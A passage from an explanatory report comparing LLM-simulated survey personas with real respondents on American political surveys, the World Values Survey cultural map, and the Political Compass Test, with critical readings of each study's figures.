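| Generated life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
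| Bang and colleagues' method | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| A second human sample | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

With Qwen, the remedies brought the correlations close to the human level, but the personas were less than half as reliable as people. When asked the same question twice, real respondents switched sides of the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time, while Qwen's personas did so 15–18% of the time. A company that surveyed these personas before and after an advertising campaign would see opinions change even if the campaign had no effect. When the researchers made Qwen's answers steadier, the correlations rose to 1.6–1.9 times the human level. Gemma's personas were already steady, and none of these remedies brought their correlations near the human level.

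The researchers' own method gives each persona lasting differences from its party by assigning it a level of political engagement, ratings of six values such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics. One strong Democrat in their sample rarely follows politics and is "noticeably more conservative" than similar people on taxes but more liberal on banking. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party more often, which is consistent with an old finding in political science that the most engaged citizens have the most consistent ideologies. The method then makes each persona's answers less random and adjusts the totals to match the real totals.

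The researchers also measured the overall distance between the simulated and human correlations. For Qwen on the survey above, the distance was 1.65 with their method, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative of similar reliability and 1.10 for a second human sample. Their method also did best in the other five combinations of two models and three surveys. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it did better than the alternatives when the researchers matched only the overall totals, but worse when they matched the totals within each party.

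Adding hobbies and routines instead left the distance at 2.10, so the improvement doesn't come from a longer prompt. The language model's contribution is less clear. When the researchers applied the same individual differences directly to the probabilities of the ordinary personas, the distance for Qwen was 1.74, almost as good as when the model read the differences in its prompt. For Gemma it was 2.46, compared with 1.70 using the prompt. In either case, the variety comes from assumptions the researchers wrote in, and the party totals come from a real survey. The method can make a simulated public more realistic, but it doesn't identify which Democrats are conservative on taxes.

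### Black Republicans and other less common respondents

Some hope that silicon samples could stand in for people whom pollsters struggle to reach. These are often people whose attributes predict different political views, and a model that relies on party may misjudge them. In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested this with 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. They report results for combinations of race and party only for GPT-3.5. They measure its error as the average difference between the real and simulated percentages supporting each policy.

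| Group | Respondents | Average error, points | Majority on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The table only partly supports Shor and colleagues' conclusion that models do much worse with rare groups such as Black Republicans. GPT-3.5's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for white ones. But it identified the majority position of Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 policies, no better than chance, compared with 25 for white Republicans. One possible reason is that Black Republicans are more evenly divided, so an error of 27 points more often puts the predicted majority on the wrong side. The sample of 121 people also has a margin of error of about nine points,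 so the real majority is uncertain on some policies.

The larger error for Republicans in general is much better established. Every model for which the draft gives errors by party, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The models could still lean left, or they could exaggerate how conservative Republicans are, and the size of the error alone doesn't show which. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the "digital twins" Pew tested, which are simulated versions of individual respondents, were also especially prone to error for Republicans, as well as for Black adults.

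### Are silicon samples good enough for averages?

Simulation may still be useful to a campaign or newspaper that needs only an accurate national figure, even if the simulated Republicans are unrealistic. In an early test by the polling company Verasight, simulated respondents missed Donald Trump's approval rating by only about four points. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* also reports errors of about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and up to 30 points for small groups. The simulation recorded about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, though the academic studies found the same pattern.

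In the draft by Shor and colleagues, GPT-3.5's average error was 17.6 points for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. Weighted by group size, these errors average 20.6 points, about twice the 10.3-point error for everyone together, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the groups are combined.

But whether opposite errors cancel out depends on the mix of people. If a model overstates Democrats' support for a policy by 20 points and understates Republicans' support by 20, its average is exact where the parties are equally large. In a state with 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans, the average would be 8 points too high. An accurate national figure is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be accurate for a state or for likely voters.

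Errors also cancel out less reliably outside politics. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), another Verasight report, compared GPT-5.2 with 2,000 American adults on 52 questions. The model's average error per answer option was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care. It came within 2.5 points on restrictions on Black Lives Matter protests, where party strongly predicts opinion, but missed by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees. On questions that allowed several answers, it never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had selected.

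Morris and Leff also found that GPT-5.2's percentages rose by only 0.82 points for each one-point rise in the real percentages, which they interpret as a tendency to spread answers too evenly. This result can be consistent with Pew's finding that simulated answers are often nearly unanimous, although the two seem to conflict. If real people split 80 to 20 on every question, and the model's answers are unanimous but match the majority on only three questions in four, the model gives the popular option 75% on average and the unpopular one 25%. The gap between the options is then 50 points in the simulation and 60 in reality, so the simulated percentages rise by 0.83 points for each real point.

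Even a correct average may not be stable. When Shor and colleagues put the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders, GPT-3.5's estimate of support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Bisbee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same prompt in April and July 2023, before and after OpenAI updated it. On average, a rating of 0 in April corresponded to 19 in July, and a rating of 100 corresponded to 94.

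Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read news-style items about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before giving their views on spending. Qwen's ordinary personas reproduced the pattern of effects well, correlating at 0.85 with the human results. But an item shifted the personas' opinions on its own topic by 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among people. The researchers' own method reduced this shift to between 0.39 and 0.48. These personas might help someone choose which messages to test on people, but they would greatly overstate how persuasive the messages are.

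Elections are a fairer test of averages, since the result isn't known when the model answers. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated margins with the results of 14 races. The typical error (root mean square) was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. An error in the margin is twice the error in either candidate's share, so the simulation was off by about four points per candidate and the polls by about three. That is a fairly good result for the simulation, but relying on party affiliation causes the least error in Senate races, because most Americans vote for their party's candidate.

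## Country prompts compared with the World Values Survey

American surveys can show which party a model's default answers resemble, but not which country. To find out which country, researchers ask the model questions from the World Values Survey without naming one. They then ask again with cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person from a named country. This usually brings the answers closer to those of that country's people, but for some countries, including several that the default answers already resembled, it makes them much less accurate.

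### Ten questions and two axes

Much of this research uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, on which each country is a point. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Ten survey questions determine a country's position. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, assign five of them to each axis:

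- *Traditional to secular*: the importance of God, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence.
- *Survival to self-expression*: happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether security matters more than self-expression.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, worked out how to place a language model on the same map. They applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of answers that capture the most variation, to 393,536 survey responses from 2005 to 2022. For each answer, they subtract the human average, divide by the human standard deviation and multiply by a weight. Adding up the results gives each respondent two scores, PC1 and PC2, which they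 rescale:

horizontal position = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. A model's position is calculated from its ten answers using the same steps, with the human averages, standard deviations and weights. The distance between the model and the country is the straight-line distance between their positions.

The map describes differences between countries better than differences between individuals. Its two axes account for 39% of the variation among individual respondents in Tao and colleagues' data, but about 71% of the variation between societies, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

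Using these weights also assumes that a model's answers correlate with each other as people's do. Williams, Weeber and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), using 193 World Values Survey questions and the small model phi-3. Neither persona prompts nor extra training on text by members of a group reproduced the human correlations between questions. Two models can therefore have the same position on the map but answer several of the ten questions differently.

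### Five GPT models and 107 countries

In the 2024 version of their study, Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories. Their default prompt began "You are an average human being", and variants used descriptions such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen" instead. These descriptions assign a minimal identity but no nationality. For cultural prompting, they added a country, as in "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". They used a temperature of 0 and averaged each model's position over ten wordings, except for GPT-3, which they tested with one.

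When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan's, at 4.10.

| Model | Average distance, no country | Average distance, country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
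| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The share of countries that improved is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 12%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o.

Naming Jordan in the prompt, for example, reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's on the map from 4.10 to 0.36. A model can therefore answer like a country's people even when its default answers are far from theirs. More recently, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) placed models on the same axes for each country and survey wave, and found that they represented differences between countries better than changes within them over time.

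### Why Finland got worse

When GPT-4o answered as a Finn, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. If it had ignored the prompt and kept its default answers, the distance would have stayed at 0.20. The prompt must therefore have moved its answers at least 2.23 units from the default, when a move of 0.20 would have been enough to match Finland. Nearly all the error came from the prompt. The retained share is not useful when the default is this close to the country.

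The same thing happened with Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, which all started within 0.6 units of the default and ended more than 2 units away. Taiwan differed because it was already 2.40 units from the default, and naming it in the prompt increased the distance to 3.94.

Tao and colleagues don't establish why these personas were so inaccurate. GPT-4o may have exaggerated what it associates with Finns, but the distances alone can't show this.

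Part of the cause may be that a model at a temperature of 0 gives one answer, while a country's survey respondents give thousands. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that the average rating for the importance of God, on a scale from 1 to 10, is 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China. But the most common American answer is 10, and the most common Chinese answer is 1. A model that correctly gave each country's most common answer would still exaggerate the difference, putting the countries 9 points apart instead of 3.9.

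The average distance of 1.57 that remained for GPT-4o mixes two kinds of error. In some countries, the model's answers may not have shifted far enough from its default, while in others they shifted when they should have stayed the same. The ratio of 1.57 to 2.42, which is 65%, therefore doesn't measure how much of the default remained.

### The default position of Chinese models

OpenAI's models might resemble Western countries because an American company trained them, largely on English text. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test without country prompts on twelve models, including four from China and one trained further on Arabic text. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map all fell in its self-expression half. The table shows seven of these ten.

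| Model | Developer's location | Survival (low) to self-expression (high) | Traditional (low) to secular (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

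The models share a lean toward self-expression but differ much more on the other axis, where even two versions of Qwen2.5 are more than four units apart. "Western" is therefore a loose description of their shared default.

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this lean more to the instrument, ten English questions on a two-dimensional map, than to the training data. They point out that Chinese training text didn't move the Qwen models toward China. They also found that rewording the prompts could change the results. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

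The measure of this fragility is the variation in a model's answers across repeated runs and rewordings, divided by the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. In those cases, the test can't reliably distinguish one model from another, but it may still distinguish the models from Jordanians. If every model gave almost the same answer, the ratio would be high because the models differed so little, even if their shared lean was obvious. On average, changing the tone pushed the models further toward self-expression, so the neutral wording didn't create the lean.

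The evidence that the instrument is responsible is incomplete. All the questions were in English, so the study can't show what happens with another instrument, and the Chinese models may have learned from much of the same English text as the American ones. The Arabic model, AceGPT-7B, would have been a useful test, but it has no position on the map because it refused to answer the question about national pride. Llama 3.1-8B is also missing from the map because it refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion.

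### Playing a person and predicting one

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared answers directly on 101 World Values Survey questions, without using the map. They tested four newer models on 13 combinations of country and language, such as Egypt in Arabic and Mexico in Spanish. Each model answered in the local language under four conditions: with no country named, after the user said "I am from Egypt", after an instruction to answer as if from Egypt, and when asked how someone from Egypt would answer.

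The researchers scored the distance between the model's prompted answer and the human distribution from 0 to 1. They then subtracted this distance from that of the model's default answer in English. A positive number in the table means the prompt brought the model's answer closer to the human distribution.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona from the country | Prediction about the country |
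|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Personas brought all four models' answers only slightly closer to the country's. GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.344 to 0.313, a 9% drop. The persona changed its answers by an average of 0.193, so most of the change didn't bring them closer to the country's. Asking for a prediction reduced the distance by 21%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini predicted better than they played a persona in all 13 combinations, and Qwen did so in 11. The earlier loneliness study found the same with GPT-5.6 Terra, which estimated an age gap much better than it reproduced one when playing personas.

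GPT-5.4 predicted Egyptians' answers more accurately than it gave them in character, so its persona answers fell short at least partly because the prompt didn't bring out knowledge the model has. Claude did no better when predicting. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

Some of the remaining distance would exist even if a model always chose the best possible answer, because each model gave only one answer per question, while people in a real population give different answers.

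The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were smallest for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where even predictions moved GPT-5.4 only 0.010 to 0.025 closer to the survey answers and moved Qwen further away. This resembles the Finnish result. A country prompt has little to correct where people already answer much as the model does by default, and it can make the match worse.

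### Changing the language instead of the country

Some users never mention their country but write in their own language. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, switching from English to the local language changed the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average. For every model, this was more than half the change a persona produced. But in three of the four models, the answers moved slightly away from those of people who speak the language. The wording of a translation, or the model's training text in that language, may change an answer without making it more typical of the speakers.

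Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, separated the effects of language and nationality using TypeSafe's JEV, a model released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text, so the result can't depend on how someone interprets a written reply. They gave it 24 questions from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, in English and in Arabic, with matched Saudi and American personas and with no persona.

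Measured along a line from JEV's American personas (0) to its Saudi personas (1), the default was at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so asking in Arabic didn't make it any more Saudi. The default also lay well off the line itself, so it wasn't simply American. In one of the eight request formats, which asked in the third person which answer a respondent would choose, the Arabic default did move to the middle, at 0.53.

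Naming the nationality had a much larger effect. Hofstede's published scores provide a rough benchmark for the difference between Saudis and Americans. Along the direction of that difference, the gap between JEV's Saudi and American personas was 87% as large in English and 62% as large in Arabic. An equal pull on both groups toward one default could explain the smaller gaps, but not the reversal on one of the six dimensions, long-term orientation. JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than its American ones on that dimension, while Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American score.

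The benchmark comes from different people and periods, so 87% does not measure accuracy. But both languages are measured against the same benchmark, so comparing them is more reliable. When the researchers wrote the persona description in one language and the questions in the other, the difference between personas was smaller mainly when the questions were in Arabic. Saudi and American personas therefore differed less when both answered in Arabic than when both answered in English.

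### Accountants, police officers and pastors

Giving the persona an occupation changes a model's answers without specifying a country. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) keeps Tao and colleagues' questions but replaces the country with one of 234 occupations, as in "working as an accountant". Averaged over five open-weight models, most occupational fields stayed on the self-expression side of the map, and many were close to Protestant Europe.

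Within that region, auditors and cybersecurity analysts moved toward secular values and away from self-expression. Police and military officers moved toward the centre of the map, and pastors moved toward traditional values. Even the most extreme occupations generally didn't come close to the average position of African-Islamic countries.

These results show that a prompt can change a model's answers systematically while barely changing its broad position. A persona described only by a job will probably have the values of someone in a wealthy Western country, although most of the world's accountants and police officers live elsewhere. The study has no survey of real accountants or pastors, so it can't show whether the occupational personas are accurate.

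### Full profiles on the American survey

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detail makes a persona more accurate, using data from American respondents in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Two small models answered 31 questions with and without a profile of eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The prompts were otherwise identical.

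The profiles made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Llama-2-13B matched the respondent's exact answer 37.0% of the time without a profile and 36.6% with one, while Qwen3-4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the time. Accuracy barely changed on most questions but changed a good deal on a few.

This is weaker evidence for a surviving default than it looks, because the test scores a model on matching one individual's answer, and people with the same eight attributes often disagree. Even a perfect model of each group might gain little, and the study doesn't estimate the possible gain. The United States is also one of the countries where Wedgwood and colleagues found the least improvement, and both models in this study are much smaller than theirs.

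The gap between education groups was also smaller with the profiles, which suggests they had some effect that the averages don't show. Llama's match with the answers of highly educated people fell from 38.4% to 37.5%, while its match with those of the least educated rose from 32.9% to 36.2%. This reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 1.3. For Qwen, it shrank from 7.6 points to 5.2. The least educated group had only 45 people, so the size of the change is uncertain.

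### Dilemmas in place of survey questions

A model that answers 5 on a ten-point scale may be avoiding the question rather than keeping its default. When Dang and colleagues put survey questions directly to three small models, 40% of Qwen-3-4B's answers were 5 or 6, the middle of the scale. Llama-3.2-3B refused 10% of the questions when the prompt gave only the persona's country, and 30% when it gave a detailed profile.

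The researchers therefore turned the ten survey questions into 600 dilemmas set at work, in the family or in law. Instead of answering a question about religion, for example, a model had to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answer letters, so the model couldn't refuse or choose a middle option. With this method, all three models came out further toward secular and self-expression values than they had with direct questions.

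The size of that shift depends on a questionable conversion of each probability into a position on the original survey scale. A model that is 80% likely to choose the secular option would score the same as a person who rates the importance of God at 2.8 out of 10. But the probability measures how firmly the model makes one choice, not how religious the chooser is, and a devout employee might well prefer elective holidays. A survey of 65 Vietnamese people partly supported the method, as their direct answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten values.

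Comparisons between prompts are more reliable, because the same conversion applies to all of them. The target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. A short prompt, "You are a person living in Vietnam", worked less well than a profile describing typical Vietnamese answers to the survey. Dang and colleagues conclude that the models contain the relevant cultural information and that richer prompts make it accessible. But the profile itself supplied that information, so the improvement may show only that the models can use what is in the prompt. Llama didn't improve significantly even with the profile.

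Llama's answers did move when the researchers combined the profile with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state as it processes text. The combination brought the models significantly closer to the target in every case except Gemma-3-4B for Denmark. Steering alone was imprecise, since pushing a model along one axis of the map also moved it 72–81% as far along the other. The two axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real connection.

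### Religion moves and trust lags behind

Country prompts work best on questions about religion. When asked to predict how people in a country would answer these questions, GPT-5.4 came 0.384 closer to their actual answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen came 0.360 closer, according to Wedgwood and colleagues. GPT-5.4 placed the Arab countries well above the world average in religiosity and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it, which matches the survey. Some models' answers about gender roles, work and security also improved.

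Country prompts improved predictions least on trust in institutions and views of democracy. Qwen's predictions on both topics were slightly worse than its default answers in English. GPT-5.4 failed to reproduce the unusually high trust in institutions reported in China. For India, its answers moved too far and showed much more trust than Indians report, so a lack of improvement doesn't always mean that the model's answers were unchanged.

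Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models track socially visible differences, such as religiosity, better than those that require knowledge of particular institutions. Timing could also contribute, because the survey answers date from 2017 to 2022 and trust in a government can change after an election or a scandal, whereas a country's religiosity usually changes slowly. Personas can still improve answers about institutional trust. In Taday Morocho and colleagues' test, the American profiles increased exact matches for both models on some questions, including confidence in the United Nations.

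### Do models know their own country best?

If training text from a country gave a model that country's values, a Chinese model should do better with Chinese personas than with others. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this with 63 personas and the question about the importance of God. They asked each model 100 times per persona and compared the answers with those of real people of the same country, sex, age group and education. The survey's seventh wave has no Polish data, so they used Slovakia in place of Poland. In the table, 0 means a perfect match.

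| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the three models did best with personas from its own country. Qwen did worst with Chinese personas, giving them moderate to high religiosity, while 52% of real Chinese respondents chose the lowest rating. Qwen might have been giving its default answer despite the persona, but the researchers didn't ask the question without a persona.

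The comparison is less informative about the other two models. Chinese answers cluster at one end of the scale, so a model that gets the general direction right can match them fairly closely, whereas American answers spread from 1 to 10 and are hard to match with a narrow range of answers. The paper's account of Gemma is also inconsistent. It describes the model as answering 7 for nearly every persona, but the Chinese average is 2.8, so a constant 7 would give a distance of at least (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47. The reported distance is 0.199.

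Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models built for particular languages and found no general advantage. On predictions for Arab countries, the Arabic model Jais-2-8B did 0.022 worse than its English default, while the four general models improved by 0.036 to 0.121. The Hindi model Airavata did about as well as Claude on India but much worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini. YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when both played a Russian persona, but much worse when both predicted Russians' answers.

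Size may explain much of this. Jais and YandexGPT each have 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the largest Qwen model in the study has 235 billion. The Qwen model that did badly with Chinese personas has only 4 billion. Isolating the effect of origin would require models of the same size and design that differ only in where their training text and human feedback came from.

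## Political tests taken under assigned identities

Studies that use the Political Compass Test can measure how far an identity moves a model from its default, but not how closely a persona matches real people, because the test has no survey sample. Researchers have tried hundreds of thousands of identities. Studies tend to call them all "personas", but there are three kinds. A demographic identity gives attributes such as age, sex and state, with no politics. An ideological label names a position, such as "right-authoritarian". A biography describes an invented person's life, and may state the person's politics or only imply them.

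A political label can move a large model most of the way across the political compass, so the left-of-centre default isn't fixed. The default tends to return on questions where the assigned identity doesn't imply an opinion. Results from biographies are harder to interpret, because a language model usually writes the biographies and may slant them. Purely demographic identities are the least tested of the three, and their results are mixed.

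### From 62 answers to two scores

The makers of the test don't publish its scoring formula. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) estimated it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. On 50 sets they kept aside, the model's predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

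Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Eighteen statements count toward the economic axis, where negative scores mean left, and 43 count toward the social axis, where negative scores mean libertarian. One statement, about monopolies, counts toward neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on an economic statement and 0.47 on a social one, so both axes span about 20 points.

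These weights can produce misleading scores. Random answers would typically give a score about 2 points from the centre on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. Giving the same extreme answer to every statement would give a score of 0 on the economic axis but about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis. This is because agreement moves the score one way on 31 social statements and the other way on only 12.

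A score near the centre may come from moderate opinions, from strong opinions that cancel out, or from no consistent response to the statements. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre under every identity. Its answers leaned in the requested direction half the time, as expected by chance.

The left-of-centre default is an old finding. In the winter of 2023–24, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each (*The Political Preferences of LLMs*, 2024). On the compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrists. Five base models showed no lean to the left, but 42% of their replies weren't valid answers, so Rozado treats the result as inconclusive. Those models are now out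 of date, but the larger of Debevc and colleagues' models had the same default, averaged over 300 combinations of wording, answer format and language.

### Occupations and interests

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large test of personas on the compass. Four small models took the test as each of 200,000 characters from PersonaHub, a public collection of short machine-written descriptions, mostly of people's jobs and interests. A follow-up, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), repeated the test on versions of the same four models and added three with at least 70 billion parameters.

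In both studies, most characters landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The larger models' characters covered 37–49% of the map, compared with 14–35% for the small models. But coverage is a poor guide to how many characters are in each region, and most of the larger models' characters were still in one quadrant. On average, a character was only 0.8 to 1.6 points from the centre of its model's cluster.

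The 2024 study doesn't establish that the models' default politics persisted across 200,000 identities. The four clusters looked much alike and none was centred on its own model's default position, which a simple pull toward each default doesn't explain. The characters' descriptions also imply political views. One is a community organisation looking for legal help to fight water privatisation, and its real members would probably be on the left too. Nobody has surveyed the real counterparts of these characters, so there is no human baseline for calculating a retained share.

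The content of the descriptions affected the models' answers. In the 2025 study, Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the characters into 15 themes. Characters connected with business scored to the right of the average, and those connected with history scored to the left. Overtly political characters were overrepresented in two opposite corners. A small set of statements, such as those on regulating corporations and selling drinking water, accounted for most of the differences.

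The researchers also tested 20,000 characters from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a collection designed to match the American population. Most of these also scored as left-libertarian. This is better evidence of a lean because an unusual mix of characters is less likely to explain it, but the test has no American average for comparison. The prompts also described the characters largely through their work, so they didn't test the effects of age, sex or race alone.

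### "Right-authoritarian" and "left-libertarian"

Both studies then added one of two labels to every character and repeated the test. The table shows how far each label moved the average score in the 2025 study. Positive numbers mean a move toward the right or toward authoritarianism.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian", economic | "Right-authoritarian", social | "Left-libertarian", economic | "Left-libertarian", social |
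|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.42 | 2.66 | 0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.52 | 3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.59 | 1.36 | 2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.67 | 7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.20 | 6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.55 | 6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to a character moved every model's scores in the intended direction. In the three largest models, it moved the social score by about 7 points, roughly five times the average distance between an unlabelled character and the centre of its cluster. Rewording the instructions moved the centre of Llama-3.1-70B's cluster by only about 0.7 points. The strong response to the label shows that the three largest models' political lean isn't fixed.

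"Left-libertarian" had much smaller effects on the large models. Their starting point is enough to explain this, without any resistance to moving further left. A model that begins on the libertarian side has less distance to cover to become clearly libertarian. Suppose the two labels took Llama-3.1-70B equally far from the centre of the social axis. Moves of 7.18 and 1.90 points would then mean that the characters were at −2.64 without a label and at +4.54 or −4.54 with one.

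The economic results for the small models are much less reliable. In the 2025 paper, three of the four models moved to the right when told to be left-libertarian. In the 2024 paper, the same label had moved Mistral 2.18 points and Zephyr 1.99 points to the left. The shifts under this label reversed direction for all four models between the two papers, perhaps partly because the later study used cleaned-up persona descriptions. The shifts under the "right-authoritarian" label had the same direction in both papers.

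In a check with 100 personas, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern as the large models, with a bigger shift for "right-authoritarian". The sample is too small to conclude much about commercial systems.

### Personas for all four quadrants

Debevc and colleagues tested labels for all four quadrants and a centrist persona on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, in 14 languages. They looked at the direction of each answer as well as the total score. The table restates their results for the largest model in each family as the percentage of economic answers that leaned left and the percentage of social answers that leaned libertarian. Random answering would give 50%.

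| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, left | Gemma 3 27B, libertarian | Qwen 3 32B, left | Qwen 3 32B, libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 70 | 67 | 69 |
| Centrist | 64 | 71 | 64 | 67 |
| Libertarian left | 84 | 94 | 79 | 89 |
| Libertarian right | 15 | 70 | 24 | 68 |
| Authoritarian left | 89 | 47 | 83 | 54 |
| Authoritarian right | 23 | 19 | 33 | 25 |

The centrist persona comes closest to showing that a default can persist despite an explicit instruction. It cut Gemma's share of "strongly" answers from 61% to 21% on economic statements and from 57% to 26% on social ones, but barely changed the direction of its answers. People who call themselves centrists might also lean this way on these statements, but the study has no survey of them to compare.

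The libertarian-right persona reversed most economic answers, but the share of libertarian social answers was almost the same as with no persona. The default social answers already leaned libertarian, so this could mean either that the persona had no effect on them or that they happened to match the persona.

With the authoritarian-left persona, the share of social answers that leaned authoritarian rose from a default of 30% to 53% for Gemma and from 31% to 46% for Qwen. The authoritarian-right persona produced much higher shares, 81% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen. Debevc and colleagues describe the authoritarian-left persona as a failure because they compare the answers with chance, not with the default, and the social answers of seven of the eight models were no more authoritarian than chance.

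The default alone can't explain that shortfall, since both authoritarian personas started from the same default. They differed in the word "left" and the views that go with it. In one answer as an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B opposed punishment as revenge and argued for reforming offenders and dealing with the conditions that lead people to break the law. Refusals don't explain the shortfall, because a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the written explanations. The test may be part of the cause, since a hard-line communist could well reject a statement of racial superiority, and the compass would count that answer as libertarian.

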